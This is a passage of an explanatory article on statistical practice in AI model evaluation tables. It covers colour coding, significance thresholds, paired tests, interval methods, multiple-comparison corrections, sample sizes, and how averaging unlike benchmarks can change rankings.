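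The Gemini 3.1 Pro table seems to fall short of this rule. Without the colours, a reader has to work out from the "non-egregious" labels, or from another model's card, that a plus is bad on text safety. People who can see colours have the same difficulty if they print the page in black and white or copy the table as plain text. Criterion 1.4.1 covers only colour perception. A separate W3C guideline, 1.3, deals with access to colour information by software, such as the screen readers that blind people use.

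Using blue and orange solves part of the problem, because most people with red-green colour blindness can tell them apart. In May 2026 Google DeepMind named those colours in the text of its card for Gemini 3.5 Flash, but a footnote to the same table describes them as green and yellow. A plain-text copy shows no colours, so the reader can't tell which description is right.

Words are more reliable than colour. NYU's *Definition for WCAG 2.0 success criterion 1.4.1* suggests supplementing colour with an icon, an underline, a border or visible text. From July 2026, Google DeepMind printed "Lower is better" or "Higher is better" in each row of the safety tables for its Flash models, and from August it also replaced "%" with "pp" (percentage points) in most cells. A reader of the plain text can now tell that +5.4pp on multilingual safety is a regression.

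Arrows can replace colours, but they need their own legend. An upward arrow beside a change may mean the number rose or the result improved, and beside the name of a test it often means that higher scores are better. Printing "+5.4, worse" takes little more room and avoids the ambiguity. Heat maps need numbers in the cells as well as colours, because both ends of a scale that runs from dark red through white to dark green come out the same dark grey on a black-and-white printer.

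## How is the threshold for flagging a difference chosen?

The examples so far flag a change between models A and B if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. Authors can also flag changes above a fixed number of points, changes with a p-value below some limit, or changes large enough to matter when the model is used.

The easiest rule to state is to flag any difference larger than a fixed number of points. Google DeepMind's colouring by sign is an extreme version, with a threshold of zero. The rule assumes that chance error is about the same size in every cell, which is rarely true. Suppose two equally good models each respond harmlessly to 90% of all possible prompts, and the threshold is 2 points. If each model answers 200 prompts, chance alone will produce a flag about half the time. With 5,000 prompts each, chance will produce a flag in about one comparison in a thousand.

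A fixed threshold can also flag the wrong differences. In Miller's fictional comparison, one model leads by 3.1 points on a programming test and by 2.7 points on MGSM, a set of translated school mathematics problems. The other leads by 2.5 points on a mathematics test with 5,000 questions. A threshold of 2.6 points would flag the first two leads but not the third, even though only the third is outside the margin of error.

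Using a multiple of the standard error as the threshold solves this problem if the standard error is right and the errors are roughly normal. The multiplier sets the rate of false alarms. If nothing has changed, a difference will exceed 1.96 standard errors 5% of the time and 2.58 standard errors 1% of the time. The NeurIPS checklist, which *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (2026) reproduces, lets authors print error bars of one standard error if they say so. Using those bars as a threshold would flag 32% of the cells in which nothing had changed.

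A p-value, the chance of so large a gap between equally good models, leads to the same flags: when the errors are normal, p < 0.05 means a difference of more than 1.96 standard errors. For the invented table, treating the two models' prompts as separate samples gives:

| Category | Change, in points | Standard error, in points | Size of change, in standard errors | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
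| Hate | +0.5 | 0.61 | 0.8 | 0.41 |
| Self-harm | +0.5 | 1.31 | 0.4 | 0.70 |
| Weapons | +0.5 | 0.86 | 0.6 | 0.56 |
| Fraud | +3.0 | 0.82 | 3.7 | 0.00025 |
| Drugs | −16.0 | 3.15 | 5.1 | 0.0000004 |

Standard errors and p-values don't show whether a change is important. With about 154,000 prompts per model, a fall from 98% to 97.9% would be statistically significant. Authors can instead base the threshold on the smallest difference that matters, but they have to decide what that is. Williams (2026), in *A Review of and Best Practices for Comparing Machine Learning Models*, gives one point of accuracy as an example of a difference that might be too small to matter, but adds that this depends on the level of performance. Cutting errors from 5% to 4% removes a fifth of them, while a one-point change from 25% is much less important. Similarly, a fall in a safety score from 98% to 97% means 50%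 more failures, while a fall from 80% to 79% means only 5% more. The type of harm matters too, so a developer might reasonably accept a larger fall on rude jokes than on weapons.

### Separate prompts or the same prompts

The standard error of 3.15 points for drugs assumes that the two models answered separate prompts. If both answered the same 200, an analyst can do better by counting the prompts on which they disagreed. Suppose only A responded safely to 34 prompts and only B to 2. Both were then safe on 158 and both failed on 6, which matches A's 8 failures and B's 40. With $b$ prompts that only A handled safely, $c$ that only B did, and $n$ in total:

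$$SE_{\text{paired}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

For drugs, this standard error is 2.8 points, so the 16-point fall is about 5.8 standard errors instead of 5.1. Depending on how the failures overlap, the fall could be anywhere from 4.9 to 6.2 standard errors, and the cell would get a flag in every case.

Pairing makes more difference when a change is close to the threshold. Suppose A fails on 20 of 1,000 prompts and B on 32. If the results are treated as separate samples, the fall from 98.0% to 96.8% is 1.7 standard errors and gets no flag. But if both models fail on 16 of the prompts, they disagree on only 20 others, and B fails on 16 of those 20. The paired calculation then gives 2.7 standard errors.

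The usual significance test for paired passes and fails is McNemar's test, which Williams describes. It uses only the disagreements:

$$\frac{(|b-c|-1)^2}{b+c}$$

For the drug prompts this is $31^2/36 = 26.7$. Its square root, 5.2, is comparable to the 5.8 above, and is lower partly because the test assumes the models are equally good when it computes the chance error. An exact version of the test needs no normal approximation. If the models were equally good, each of the 36 disagreements would be like a fair coin toss, and a split at least as uneven as 34 to 2 would occur about twice in a hundred million tries.

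Readers can't do any of this from a table of percentages, because two scores don't show how often the models disagreed. Miller therefore asks authors to report the paired standard error and the correlation between the two models' scores.

### Few prompts, or scores near 100%

The multiplier of 1.96 relies on a normal approximation from the central limit theorem (CLT), which needs many scores. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) tested this approximation on small benchmarks by simulating models with true accuracies anywhere from 0% to 100% on tests of 3, 10, 30 or 100 questions. They counted how often each kind of interval contained the true accuracy. The standard 95% interval contained it only 92.5% of the time with 100 questions, and less often with fewer questions.

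Safety scores are usually near 100%, where the standard interval is less reliable. It has zero width for a perfect score and can extend beyond 100% for other scores. With 200 prompts, this happens for any score above 98.1% but below 100%, so B's 99.5% on weapons gets an interval from 98.5% to 100.5%. The NeurIPS checklist warns authors against printing error bars that go out of range.

Bowyer and colleagues recommend two replacements. The Wilson interval, from 1927, is

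$$\frac{1}{1+z^2/n}\left(\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}\right)$$

where $\hat p$ is the observed score and $z$ is 1.96. For B's score on weapons it runs from 97.2% to 99.9%. For a perfect score on 200 prompts it runs from 98.1% to 100%.

The other replacement is Bayesian. The analyst first treats every true rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely, then updates on the results. After $s$ passes and $f$ failures, the true rate has a Beta distribution with parameters $1+s$ and $1+f$. A perfect score on 200 prompts gives an interval with a lower end of 98.2%, almost the same as Wilson's. Both methods take only a few lines of code. The bootstrap, which draws new samples at random from the results, doesn't help here because every new sample would also be a perfect score.

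Bowyer and colleagues mention an interval by Newcombe for the difference between two models, which combines two Wilson intervals. On self-harm, where A scored 98% and B 98.5%, the standard interval for the change from A to B runs from 2.1 points worse to 3.1 points better. Newcombe's runs from 2.6 points worse to 3.7 points better.

This matters little for an overall score on thousands of prompts, where Bowyer and colleagues accept the normal approximation. They don't name a minimum number of items, since it depends on the benchmark, but they note that large benchmarks often consist of small subtasks, which analysts should treat separately. FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, had about 300 problems in 23 categories when they wrote, with fewer than three problems in some categories.

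### When a table has many cells

A 5% rate of false alarms applies to each cell separately. If a table has 20 independent cells and nothing has changed in any of them, the chance of at least one false flag is

$$1 - 0.95^{20} = 64\%$$

The same calculation gives 56% for the 16 policy areas in Anthropic's tests of harmful requests. About half of false flags would be apparent improvements rather than regressions, so the chance of at least one false regression among 20 cells is 40%.

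Authors can make this worse by searching for a significant result. *Best Practices for Empirical Meta-Algorithmic Research* (Eimer, Schäpermeier and colleagues, 2025) describes researchers who find nothing significant in a full dataset and then test subsets of it. With 20 subsets, they should expect one significant result by chance. Eimer and colleagues advise choosing the tests when designing the experiment.

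The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests. With 20 cells, a change is flagged only if its p-value is below 0.0025, which corresponds to a change of about 3.0 standard errors. This keeps the chance of any false flag in the table to at most 5%, whether or not the cells are independent.

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, published in 1995, limits the share of flags that are false. For 20 comparisons, the analyst sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th p-value is at most $k \times 0.05/20$, and flags the cells with the $k$ smallest p-values. If the tests are independent, on average no more than 5% of the flags are false.

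Suppose the six smallest p-values in a 20-cell table are 0.001, 0.004, 0.007, 0.009, 0.012 and 0.03, and the rest are above 0.05. An uncorrected threshold of 0.05 flags all six cells. Bonferroni lowers the threshold to $0.05/20 = 0.0025$ and flags only the first. Benjamini-Hochberg flags five, because the fifth p-value is below $5 \times 0.0025 = 0.0125$ but the sixth is above $6 \times 0.0025 = 0.015$.

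Both corrections cause the analyst to miss more real regressions. If a test has enough prompts to detect a given regression 80% of the time at the ordinary threshold, it will detect that regression only 41% of the time with a Bonferroni correction for 20 cells. Benjamini-Hochberg is less strict when many cells have changed, but a single regression among 19 unchanged cells will usually have to meet the same 0.0025 threshold. This is a drawback for safety tables, where readers want to find a fall in even one category.

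The procedure can also make flagged regressions less reliable when improvements are in the same list. If ten cells show large improvements, a regression gets a flag with a p-value as high as $11 \times 0.0025 = 0.0275$. The 5% limit applies to all the flags together, so the few regressions among them could be false much more often than that. Testing for regressions in a separate list avoids this.

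### How many prompts are enough?

The power of a test is the probability that it will detect a real change of a given size. By convention, researchers usually aim for 80%. To detect a difference between true scores $p_A$ and $p_B$, using separate samples and the ordinary 5% threshold, each model must answer this many prompts:

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\big[p_A(1-p_A) + p_B(1-p_B)\big]}{(p_A - p_B)^2}$$

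The formula uses 0.84 because a normally distributed value has an 80% chance of being above the point 0.84 standard deviations below its mean. For a fall from 98% to 97%, the formula gives about 3,800 prompts per model, or about 7,300 with a Bonferroni correction for 20 cells.

Categories in safety tests are often much smaller. With 200 prompts per model, the chance of detecting a fall from 98% to 97% is about one in ten. For an 80% chance, the score would have to fall to about 92%, meaning the model fails four times as often as before.

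Using the same prompts for both models can greatly reduce the number needed. If B fails on every prompt that A fails on, plus another 1% of prompts, about 780 prompts are enough. If B's failures are independent of A's, the analyst still needs 3,800.

Miller gives a similar formula for scores that are not simply pass or fail. In his example, detecting a 3-point difference with 80% power takes 969 questions, and he concludes that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000. Having each model answer every question several times also helps, because it removes some of the randomness in the answers. In his calculation for a benchmark of 198 questions, going from one answer per question to ten reduces the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5. Further answers help less and less, because there are still only 198 questions.

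### "Not statistically significant"

A change that isn't significant may still be real. B scores half a point higher than A on self-harm, but the 95% interval for the change runs from about 2 points worse to 3 points better. A developer could correctly report no significant regression on self-harm, even though the results are compatible with B failing twice as often as A.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says that, on harmful requests combining text and images, Astra generally improved on OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and that the regression on hate is "not statistically significant". The passage doesn't name the test or give the number of prompts or a confidence interval. It addresses statistical significance only for the regression, not for the improvements.

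Readers can learn very little from the statement without the number of prompts. If each model had answered 200 prompts and the score had fallen from 95% to 91%, the fall would not have been significant either, even though failures had risen from 10 to 18. The 95% interval for the change would run from 9 points worse to 1 point better. OpenAI prints 95% intervals in the same card for its tests of fixed jailbreak prompts, which try to trick the model into giving harmful help. An interval for the hate score would let readers see how large a regression the test could have missed.

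Drug trials have a standard method for this problem, called non-inferiority testing. To show that a new drug is no worse than an existing one, researchers first choose a margin, the largest loss they would accept. They claim non-inferiority only if the whole 95% interval for the difference lies above that loss. Unlike in an ordinary significance test, they start by assuming that the new drug is unacceptably worse and need evidence to reject that.

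With a margin of one point, the invented table gives these results:

| Category | 95% interval for B's change, in points | Significant change? | Non-inferior? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | −0.7 to +1.7 | no | yes |
| Self-harm | −2.1 to +3.1 | no | not shown |
| Weapons | −1.2 to +2.2 | no | not shown |
| Fraud | +1.4 to +4.6 | yes, better | yes |
| Drugs | −22.2 to −9.8 | yes, worse | no |

Newcombe's intervals lead to the same conclusions. The ordinary test gives the same result for hate, self-harm and weapons, though only the hate category has enough prompts to rule out a drop of more than one point.

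Non-inferiority testing needs large samples. If both models have a true rate of 98%, a test with a one-point margin needs about 3,100 prompts per model for 80% power. The margin has to be chosen before the test, because otherwise a developer could look at the results, pick 3 points and declare B non-inferior on self-harm. A 3-point margin below 98% would also allow the failure rate to rise from 2% to 5%, which many people would not accept for suicide prompts.

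### Should tables use significance tests at all?

Many statisticians object to any rule that sorts results into significant and not significant. Williams cites the American Statistical Association's 2016 statement on p-values, which warns against basing decisions only on whether a p-value passes a threshold. People often misread a p-value as the probability that the models are equally good, and it doesn't measure the size of a difference.

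In a 2022 post on a statistics blog, a computer science professor who signs herself Jessica complains that computer scientists treat significance tests as the standard way to analyse data. She has seen authors in other fields stop asking how large a difference is, or whether it matters in use, once a test becomes the convention. A commenter replies that machine-learning papers often claim superiority from single scores, and that a test at least shows whether chance could explain the lead. Jessica concedes that tests could improve on that, but she won't support making them the norm.

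The commenter has a point, since many bold scores have no statistics behind them. But that is a reason to report uncertainty, which a confidence interval does while also showing the size of the difference. Bestgen (2022), in *Please, Don't Forget the Difference and the Confidence Interval*, compared five systems that judge opinions in laptop reviews. One led another by almost 5 points of accuracy, with a 95% interval from 1.3 to 8 points. A test would show only that the lead was significant. The interval also shows that it could be anywhere from nearly negligible to substantial.

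Bestgen also reran a published comparison of versions of a system that rates the emotion in tweets, using 20 random divisions of the data. In three of the six comparisons, the difference was significant in three to seven of the 20 divisions, so a researcher who used only one division could have reached either conclusion. The intervals were more consistent, and in every division they included differences close to zero.

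Bestgen sees no reason to apply a Bonferroni correction to intervals, because he uses them to estimate a difference rather than test it. This is reasonable for someone reading one row. But an author who colours every cell whose interval excludes zero is using the intervals as tests. With 20 independent 95% intervals and no real differences, the chance of at least one false flag is 64%.

Williams recommends Bayesian methods instead. The analyst chooses a "region of practical equivalence", a range of differences too small to matter, and calculates the probabilities that the true difference is below, inside or above it. If one of the three reaches, say, 95%, the analyst accepts that conclusion. Otherwise the result is undecided. If the region for self-harm in the invented table is one point either way, and every true rate is assumed to be equally likely beforehand, there is roughly a 15% chance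 that B is worse by more than a point, a 50% chance that the models are practically equivalent and a 35% chance that B is better by more than a point.

An undecided result is useful because it keeps authors from treating a lack of evidence as evidence of no difference. In one of Williams's examples, which compares two classifiers on videos of mice, a t-test gave a p-value of 0.38, which many authors would report as no difference. The Bayesian analysis put the probability of practical equivalence at only 66%, so Williams leaves the question open.

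The Bayesian rule can also be stricter than a significance test. Williams compared a language model with a smaller, specialised network on sentences that mix two languages, in 11 language pairs. McNemar's test found a significant difference for Danish and English (p = 0.045) and for Turkish and English (p = 0.00067). The Bayesian method confirmed only the second. A Bonferroni correction for 11 tests would also have kept only the second, since it lowers the significance threshold to 0.0045.

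Bayesian methods still require judgement. The 95% cut-off is as much a convention as the 5% significance level, and somebody has to choose the region of equivalence. The starting assumption about the true rates can also matter, although in Bowyer and colleagues' simulations a uniform assumption generally did no worse than the normal approximation, even when the true rates followed a different pattern. For a safety table, the main advantage of these methods is that they give a probability of regression, which a developer can weigh against the consequences of being wrong.

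### The case for more false alarms in safety tables

A strict threshold makes sense in a table of capabilities, because developers want their model to win and requiring strong evidence makes it harder for them to claim a win that is due to chance. In a safety table, the same threshold favours the developer, who would prefer to find no regressions. A small or noisy test makes any regression less likely to be significant, so a developer who tested only 50 prompts per category would have few cells flagged red.

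The costs of the two errors also differ. After a false alarm, someone has to read some responses or run more prompts. After a missed regression, the developer may release a model that gives more people harmful help. If $C_F$ is the cost of a false alarm and $C_M$ the cost of a miss, flagging a cell is worthwhile when

$$P(\text{regression}) > \frac{C_F}{C_F + C_M}$$

Williams gives the same advice for classifiers, whose thresholds should reflect how serious false positives are relative to false negatives. If missing a regression of more than one point is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is a 10% probability of such a regression. The self-harm cell in the invented table has a probability of about 15%, so it would get a flag even though B has the higher score.

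But more false alarms also cause problems. Reviewers who keep finding that flagged differences aren't real may stop looking carefully. A developer might respond to a false regression by training the model to refuse more, which would make it less useful without making it safer.

Retesting flagged cells on fresh prompts can reduce both missed and false regressions. Suppose a table has 20 categories with 1,000 prompts each, and one score has really fallen from 98% to 97%. The usual threshold of 1.96 standard errors would flag that fall 30% of the time. A threshold of 0.84 standard errors would flag it 72% of the time, but would also flag about four of the unchanged categories as regressions. If the developer then ran 3,800 new prompts on each flagged category and applied the usual threshold, the real fall would pass both stages 58% of the time, and only about one table in ten would contain a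 false regression. This would take about 38,000 prompts per model. Running 3,800 prompts in every category from the start would detect the fall 80% of the time, but would take twice as many prompts.

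## What does an average over unlike tasks measure?

The five harmless response rates in the invented table are at least scores of the same kind. Many results tables also average tests that have little in common, such as a multiple-choice exam, a set of programming jobs and a rating from head-to-head comparisons. Such an average depends on the weight of each test and on the unit of each score. If $s_t$ is a model's score on test $t$, $u_t$ converts that score into a common unit, and the weights $w_t$ add up to 1, then

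$$\text{average} = \sum_t w_t\,u_t(s_t)$$

Authors who take a simple average of the percentages also choose weights and units, because they weight every test equally and treat a point on one test as worth a point on any other.

### How the rule can change the winner

Suppose model X scores 80% on a test with four answer options per question and 30% on an open-ended test, while model Y scores 70% and 42%. Researchers use all the rules below, where $T$ is the number of tests and $m$ is the number of models.

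| Rule | Formula | X | Y | Better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw mean | $\frac{1}{T}\sum_t s_t$ | 55 | 56 | Y |
| Chance-corrected mean | $\frac{100}{T}\sum_t \frac{s_t-c_t}{100-c_t}$ | 51.7 | 51.0 | X |
| Mean ratio to a baseline | $\frac{1}{T}\sum_t \frac{s_t}{b_t}$ | 1.55 | 1.75 | Y |
| Geometric mean | $\left(\prod_t s_t\right)^{1/T}$ | 49.0 | 54.2 | Y |
| Mean rank (lower is better) | $\bar r=\frac{1}{T}\sum_t r_t$ | 1.5 | 1.5 | tie |
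| Mean win rate | $\frac{m-\bar r}{m-1}$ | 50% | 50% | tie |

Here $c_t$ is the score from guessing (25% on the four-choice test and zero on the other), $b_t$ is the baseline model's score (set at 50% and 20%), and $r_t$ is a model's rank on the test.

Y has the higher raw mean because its 12-point lead on the open-ended test is larger than X's 10-point lead on the four-choice test. Correcting for chance puts X ahead. Only 75 points of the four-choice scale lie above guessing, so each becomes worth 1.33 points and X's lead grows to 13.3. The correction is approximate, since a model that can rule out two of the four options will guess right half the time.

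The geometric mean depends on the ratios between scores. Y's 42% is 40% higher than X's 30%, while X's 80% is only 14% higher than Y's 70%. Multiplying every score on a test by a constant doesn't change the order of the models, which is useful when tests have different units. But a zero on any test makes the whole mean zero, and the winner can depend on whether the author counts successes or failures. X is better when the author counts failures, because its error rates of 20% and 70% have a geometric mean of 37.4, while Y's 30% and 58% have one of 41.7.

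Dehghani and colleagues suggest using the geometric mean to correct the raw mean's bias towards tests with more room for improvement. For percentages of correct answers, it seems more likely to make that bias worse, because a one-point gain at 30% raises the geometric mean about three times as much as one at 90%.

Mean rank and mean win rate ignore how far apart the models' scores are. A model's win rate is the share of its comparisons with other models, across all the tests, that it wins. If there are no ties or missing results, both measures always rank the models in the same order. Dehghani and colleagues also mention a version that groups accuracies into one-point bins before ranking them, so that a lead of a tenth of a point usually doesn't affect the ranking.

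A two-level mean averages the tests within each category first and then averages the categories. With $C$ categories, where category $c$ contains $T_c$ tests:

$$\frac{1}{C}\sum_c \frac{1}{T_c}\sum_{t \in c} s_t$$

If X and Y's two tests are each a category, the two-level mean is the same as the raw mean. If the author then adds a second four-choice test, and both models score the same on it as on the first, the raw means become 63.3 for X and 60.7 for Y, which puts X ahead. The two-level means stay at 55 for X and 56 for Y.

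VTAB, a suite of 19 image tasks, has seven tasks with ordinary photographs, four with specialist images such as medical scans, and eight about the structure of a scene. In a raw mean, each task counts for 5.3%. In a two-level mean, which averages the three group means, each specialist task counts for 8.3% and each structure task for 4.2%. Dehghani and colleagues point out that two of the structure tasks use the same images, so a raw mean counts those images twice. Grouping reduces such double counting but requires someone to choose the groups.

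Some papers state the exchange rate between scales. *PMO-Dock* (2026), a benchmark for software that designs drug-like molecules, has three category scores on different scales. To compute a normalised average, it divides the first score by 20 and the second by 5, then takes the mean of all three. A gain of 20 on the first scale therefore counts the same as a gain of 5 on the second or 1 on the third. Different divisors could change which software ranks first.

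### Equal weights, unequal influence

A test can dominate a raw mean without having a larger stated weight. Suppose four models score 92%, 91%, 90% and 89% on one test and 20%, 35%, 50% and 65% on another. Their raw means are 56%, 63%, 70% and 77%. Ranking the models by these means reverses their order on the first test, although both tests have a weight of one half.

The spread of the scores causes this. When the scores on different tests are uncorrelated, a test's share of the variance in the raw mean is

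$$\frac{\sigma_t^2}{\sum_k \sigma_k^2}$$

where $\sigma_t$ is the standard deviation of the models' scores on test $t$. With standard deviations of 1 point and 10 points, the second test accounts for 99% of the variance. For this reason, adding an easy test on which every model scores about 98% does almost nothing to a ranking.

Atari games are an extreme case. Researchers usually report an agent's score on each game relative to a human player's, and on a few games, such as Atlantis, agents score orders of magnitude higher than people do. According to Dehghani and colleagues, these games dominate the mean, so researchers increasingly report the median over games. The mean and the median rank the methods differently. In Dehghani and colleagues' data for seven methods on 46 games, the ranking on a single game correlated with the ranking by the median at only about 0.49 on average.

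An author can give the tests equal influence by dividing each test's scores by their standard deviation. The three-point range on the first test above would then count as much as the 45-point range on the second, even if the three points were mostly due to chance. The standard deviations also depend on which models are in the table, so adding one very weak model could change the order of two strong ones.

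### The choice of a reference

Computer engineers had this problem long before machine-learning researchers did. They compare computers by timing each one on several programs, and often divide the times by those of a reference machine. In 1986, Philip Fleming and John Wallace argued that engineers shouldn't take the arithmetic mean of such ratios, because the choice of reference machine can change the ranking.

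Suppose computer A takes 10 seconds on one program and 40 on another, while computer B takes 20 seconds on each. With A as the reference, B's time ratios are 2 and 0.5, and their mean is 1.25, so B looks 25% slower. With B as the reference, A's ratios are 0.5 and 2, so A looks 25% slower. The geometric mean is 1 whichever computer is the reference, which is why Fleming and Wallace recommended it for ratios. But it doesn't reflect total time. B finishes both programs in 40 seconds and A needs 50, so somebody who runs each program equally often should choose B, even though the geometric mean rates the two computers equal.

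The choice of baseline also affects whether model X or model Y ranks higher. With the table's baseline scores of 50% and 20%, Y wins by 1.75 to 1.55. With baseline scores of 30% and 40%, X wins by 1.71 to 1.69. Subtracting the baseline's scores instead of dividing by them would avoid this problem, because every model would lose the same amount on each test, but the models would then rank in the same order as they do by raw mean.

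A current example is the averaging method in Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Reflection is an AI developer and Beam is its first open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download it. For each benchmark $e$, Reflection picks a lower reference $f_e$, the score of a model it wants to match or beat, and an upper reference $h_e$, the score of a stronger model that serves as the target. It converts model $m$'s score as follows:

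$$z_{m,e} = \frac{s_{m,e}-f_e}{h_e-f_e}$$

The lower reference becomes 0 and the upper one 1, and scores outside that range stay as they are. Reflection then averages the scores within each category, such as safety or instruction-following, and averages the category means.

This puts every benchmark on a scale with the same two reference points, but the weight of a percentage point then depends on how far apart the reference models' scores are. If they scored 88% and 90% on one benchmark and 40% and 70% on another, each point is worth 0.5 on the first but only 0.033 on the second. A benchmark on which the two models did about equally well could therefore have a large effect on the average. Reflection replaced the upper references with stronger models during development, and it warns that averages are comparable only if they use the same references.

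Reflection uses a paired bootstrap to decide whether two versions differ. It resamples the items at random with replacement, so some items appear several times and others not at all. Both models' results on an item stay together, as do repeated attempts at it. Reflection then recomputes the two overall scores and their difference, and does this 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the differences form the confidence interval, and the difference counts as significant if that interval excludes zero.

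Reflection notes that the interval leaves out luck in training, systematic grading errors and uncertainty in the references. The interval also treats the list of benchmarks as fixed, so it can't show whether a different list would have favoured the other version. *PMO-Dock* addresses that question with a separate calculation that resamples the test tasks as well as the random seeds and counts how often each method beats each of the others.

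Reflection uses the overall score internally, both as a summary and as a target for improvement. Flawed weights could do more harm there than in a published table, because they would affect which version of the model the developer keeps.

### The choice of tests

A test that isn't in the suite has a weight of zero, so choosing tests is also a way of choosing weights. Dehghani and colleagues measured the effect of this choice by recalculating the averages of well-known suites from subsets of their tasks.

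The language suite SuperGLUE has eight tasks, which give 70 possible sets of four. When more than 55 models were ranked on each set, six different models came first at least once, and the 70 rankings produced almost 60 different top-three lists. Most of these models were variants of the same design, so some of the disagreement may well come from chance differences between close scores.

They also examined Long Range Arena, a suite for models that process very long inputs. The model with the best overall score didn't come first on any of the five tasks they considered. It kept its lead when they left out either the text classification task or the retrieval task. Leaving out a path-tracing task put a different model first, and leaving out a task with nested lists of numbers put a third model first. Among the 32 models compared on VTAB, a different one came first in each of the three categories,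 and the rankings on a few tasks were negatively correlated with the overall ranking.

Dehghani and colleagues note that an average of this kind favours all-round models, because a poor score on any task lowers it. That suits a reader who needs such a model, but it may mislead someone who needs to process only one kind of document and would do better with the model that leads on that task.

### Averages of ranks and Arrow's theorem

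HELM, a suite of language tests from Stanford, ranks models by mean win rate. Ranks seem to avoid the choice of units, but Zhang and Hardt (2024) show in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* that they bring a different problem. Zhang and Hardt treat each test as a voter who ranks the models as candidates, which lets them apply a theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1950.

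Suppose there are at least three tests and three models, and that any combination of rankings can occur. Arrow's theorem implies that no method of combining the rankings can satisfy all of these conditions:

- If every test ranks one model above another, the overall ranking does too.
- No single test decides the overall order regardless of the others.
- The overall order of two models depends only on how the tests rank those two, and not on which other models are in the table.

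The mean win rate fails the last condition. In Zhang and Hardt's example, three models take nine tests:

| Tests | Order of three models | Order with model 4 added |
|---|---|---|
| 4 tests | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 4, 3 |
| 3 tests | 2, 3, 1 | 2, 4, 3, 1 |
| 2 tests | 3, 1, 2 | 3, 1, 2, 4 |

With three models, models 1 and 2 each win 10 of their 18 comparisons, and model 3 wins 7. When model 4 is added, model 2 beats it on all nine tests and model 1 beats it on only six, so model 2 now leads by 19 wins to 16 out of 27. (Zhang and Hardt's printed fraction for model 1 implies 17 wins, but the rankings give 16, and model 2 leads either way.) Adding model 4 therefore breaks the tie, even though models 1 and 2 are still in the same order relative to each other on every test.

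Arrow's theorem doesn't apply to averages of scores, since those use more information than the ranks. They have the problem of units instead, and Zhang and Hardt measured how badly it affects real benchmarks. They asked what would happen if somebody replaced some of a test's correct answers with random ones. Every model's expected score on the test would move towards the guessing rate, but the models would stay in the same order. If a share $\alpha_t$ of the answers on test $t$ stays intact and $p_t$ is the score on the randomised ones, a model's new total is

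$$\sum_t \big[\alpha_t s_t + (1-\alpha_t)\,p_t\big]$$

The second term is the same for every model, so the new ranking depends only on $\sum_t \alpha_t s_t$. Adding random answers to a test therefore has the same effect on the ranking as reducing the test's weight. Zhang and Hardt used an optimisation program to search for the noise levels that changed the overall ranking most, and called the size of that change the benchmark's sensitivity.

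They compared sensitivity with diversity, a measure of how much the tests disagree. For $n$ tests and $m$ models, it is

$$1-\frac{12S}{n^2(m^3-m)}$$

where each model's ranks over all the tests are added up and $S$ is the sum of the squared deviations of these totals from their mean. It is 0 if all the tests give the same ranking and close to 1 if the rankings are random.

| Benchmark | Diversity | Share of model pairs that changed order | Largest move, as a share of the ranking |
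|---|---|---|---|
| SuperGLUE | 0.13 | 12% | 33% |
| GLUE | 0.16 | 11% | 72% |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 0.82 | 54% | 86% |

In GLUE's ranking of 87 models, a move of 72% is about 62 places. Across the score-based benchmarks, diversity had a correlation of 0.96 with the share of pairs that changed order and 0.77 with the largest move. Zhang and Hardt's plots contain seven real suites and three reference cases, including a purely random benchmark and one that repeats the same test 100 times. The fitted lines include those extremes, and if the correlations do too, they partly reflect the extremes.

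For 11 benchmarks that use win rates, Zhang and Hardt took the top fifth of the models and looked for the set of weaker models that would most change the order of the leaders when added. The correlations were lower, at 0.61 and 0.50. In more than half of these benchmarks, some leading model could move by at least half the ranking of the top fifth. Seven of the 11 benchmarks had only 26 models, so the top fifth was about five models and half of that ranking was two places.

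These results are worst cases. The search could leave as little as 1% of a test's answers intact, and such weights would be hard to defend. With at least half of the answers intact on every test, a model on the Open LLM Leaderboard could still move 45% of the way through the ranking of 100 models. Many of those models probably have such similar scores that a small change of weights can reorder them. Still, the trade-off is hard to avoid, because the more the tests differ in how they rank models, the more information they add and the more the overall ranking depends on the weights.

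### An index that keeps changing

The Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests language models, is a prominent average over unlike tests. It includes office projects, programming, physics research problems and questions of fact. The weights in four versions from 2026 show how much the mix can change in five months:

| Test | v4.1 (June) | v4.2 (September) | v4.3 (September) | v5.0.1 (November) |
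|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval-AA (professional work) | 20% | 10% | 10% | |
| AA-Briefcase (office projects) | | 15% | 15% | 15% |
| τ³-Banking (customer service) | 14% | 5% | | |
| AutomationBench-AA (business software) | | | 5% | 5% |
| Terminal-Bench | 16% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 8% | 10% | 10% | |
| FrontierCode (changes to software projects) | | | | 15% |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | | | | 15% |
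| Humanity's Last Exam | 12% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| GPQA (science questions) | 6% | | | |
| CritPt (physics) | 6% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| AA-Omniscience, accuracy | 8% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| AA-Omniscience, non-hallucination | 4% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| AA-LCR (long documents) | 6% | 5% | 5% | |
| GDP.pdf (professional documents) | | 10% | 10% | 5% |

Some rows contain more than one edition of a test. For example, Terminal-Bench moved from version 2.1 to the harder version 4.0 in v4.3, and by November the exam row used HLE-Diamond, a selection of 1,000 questions.

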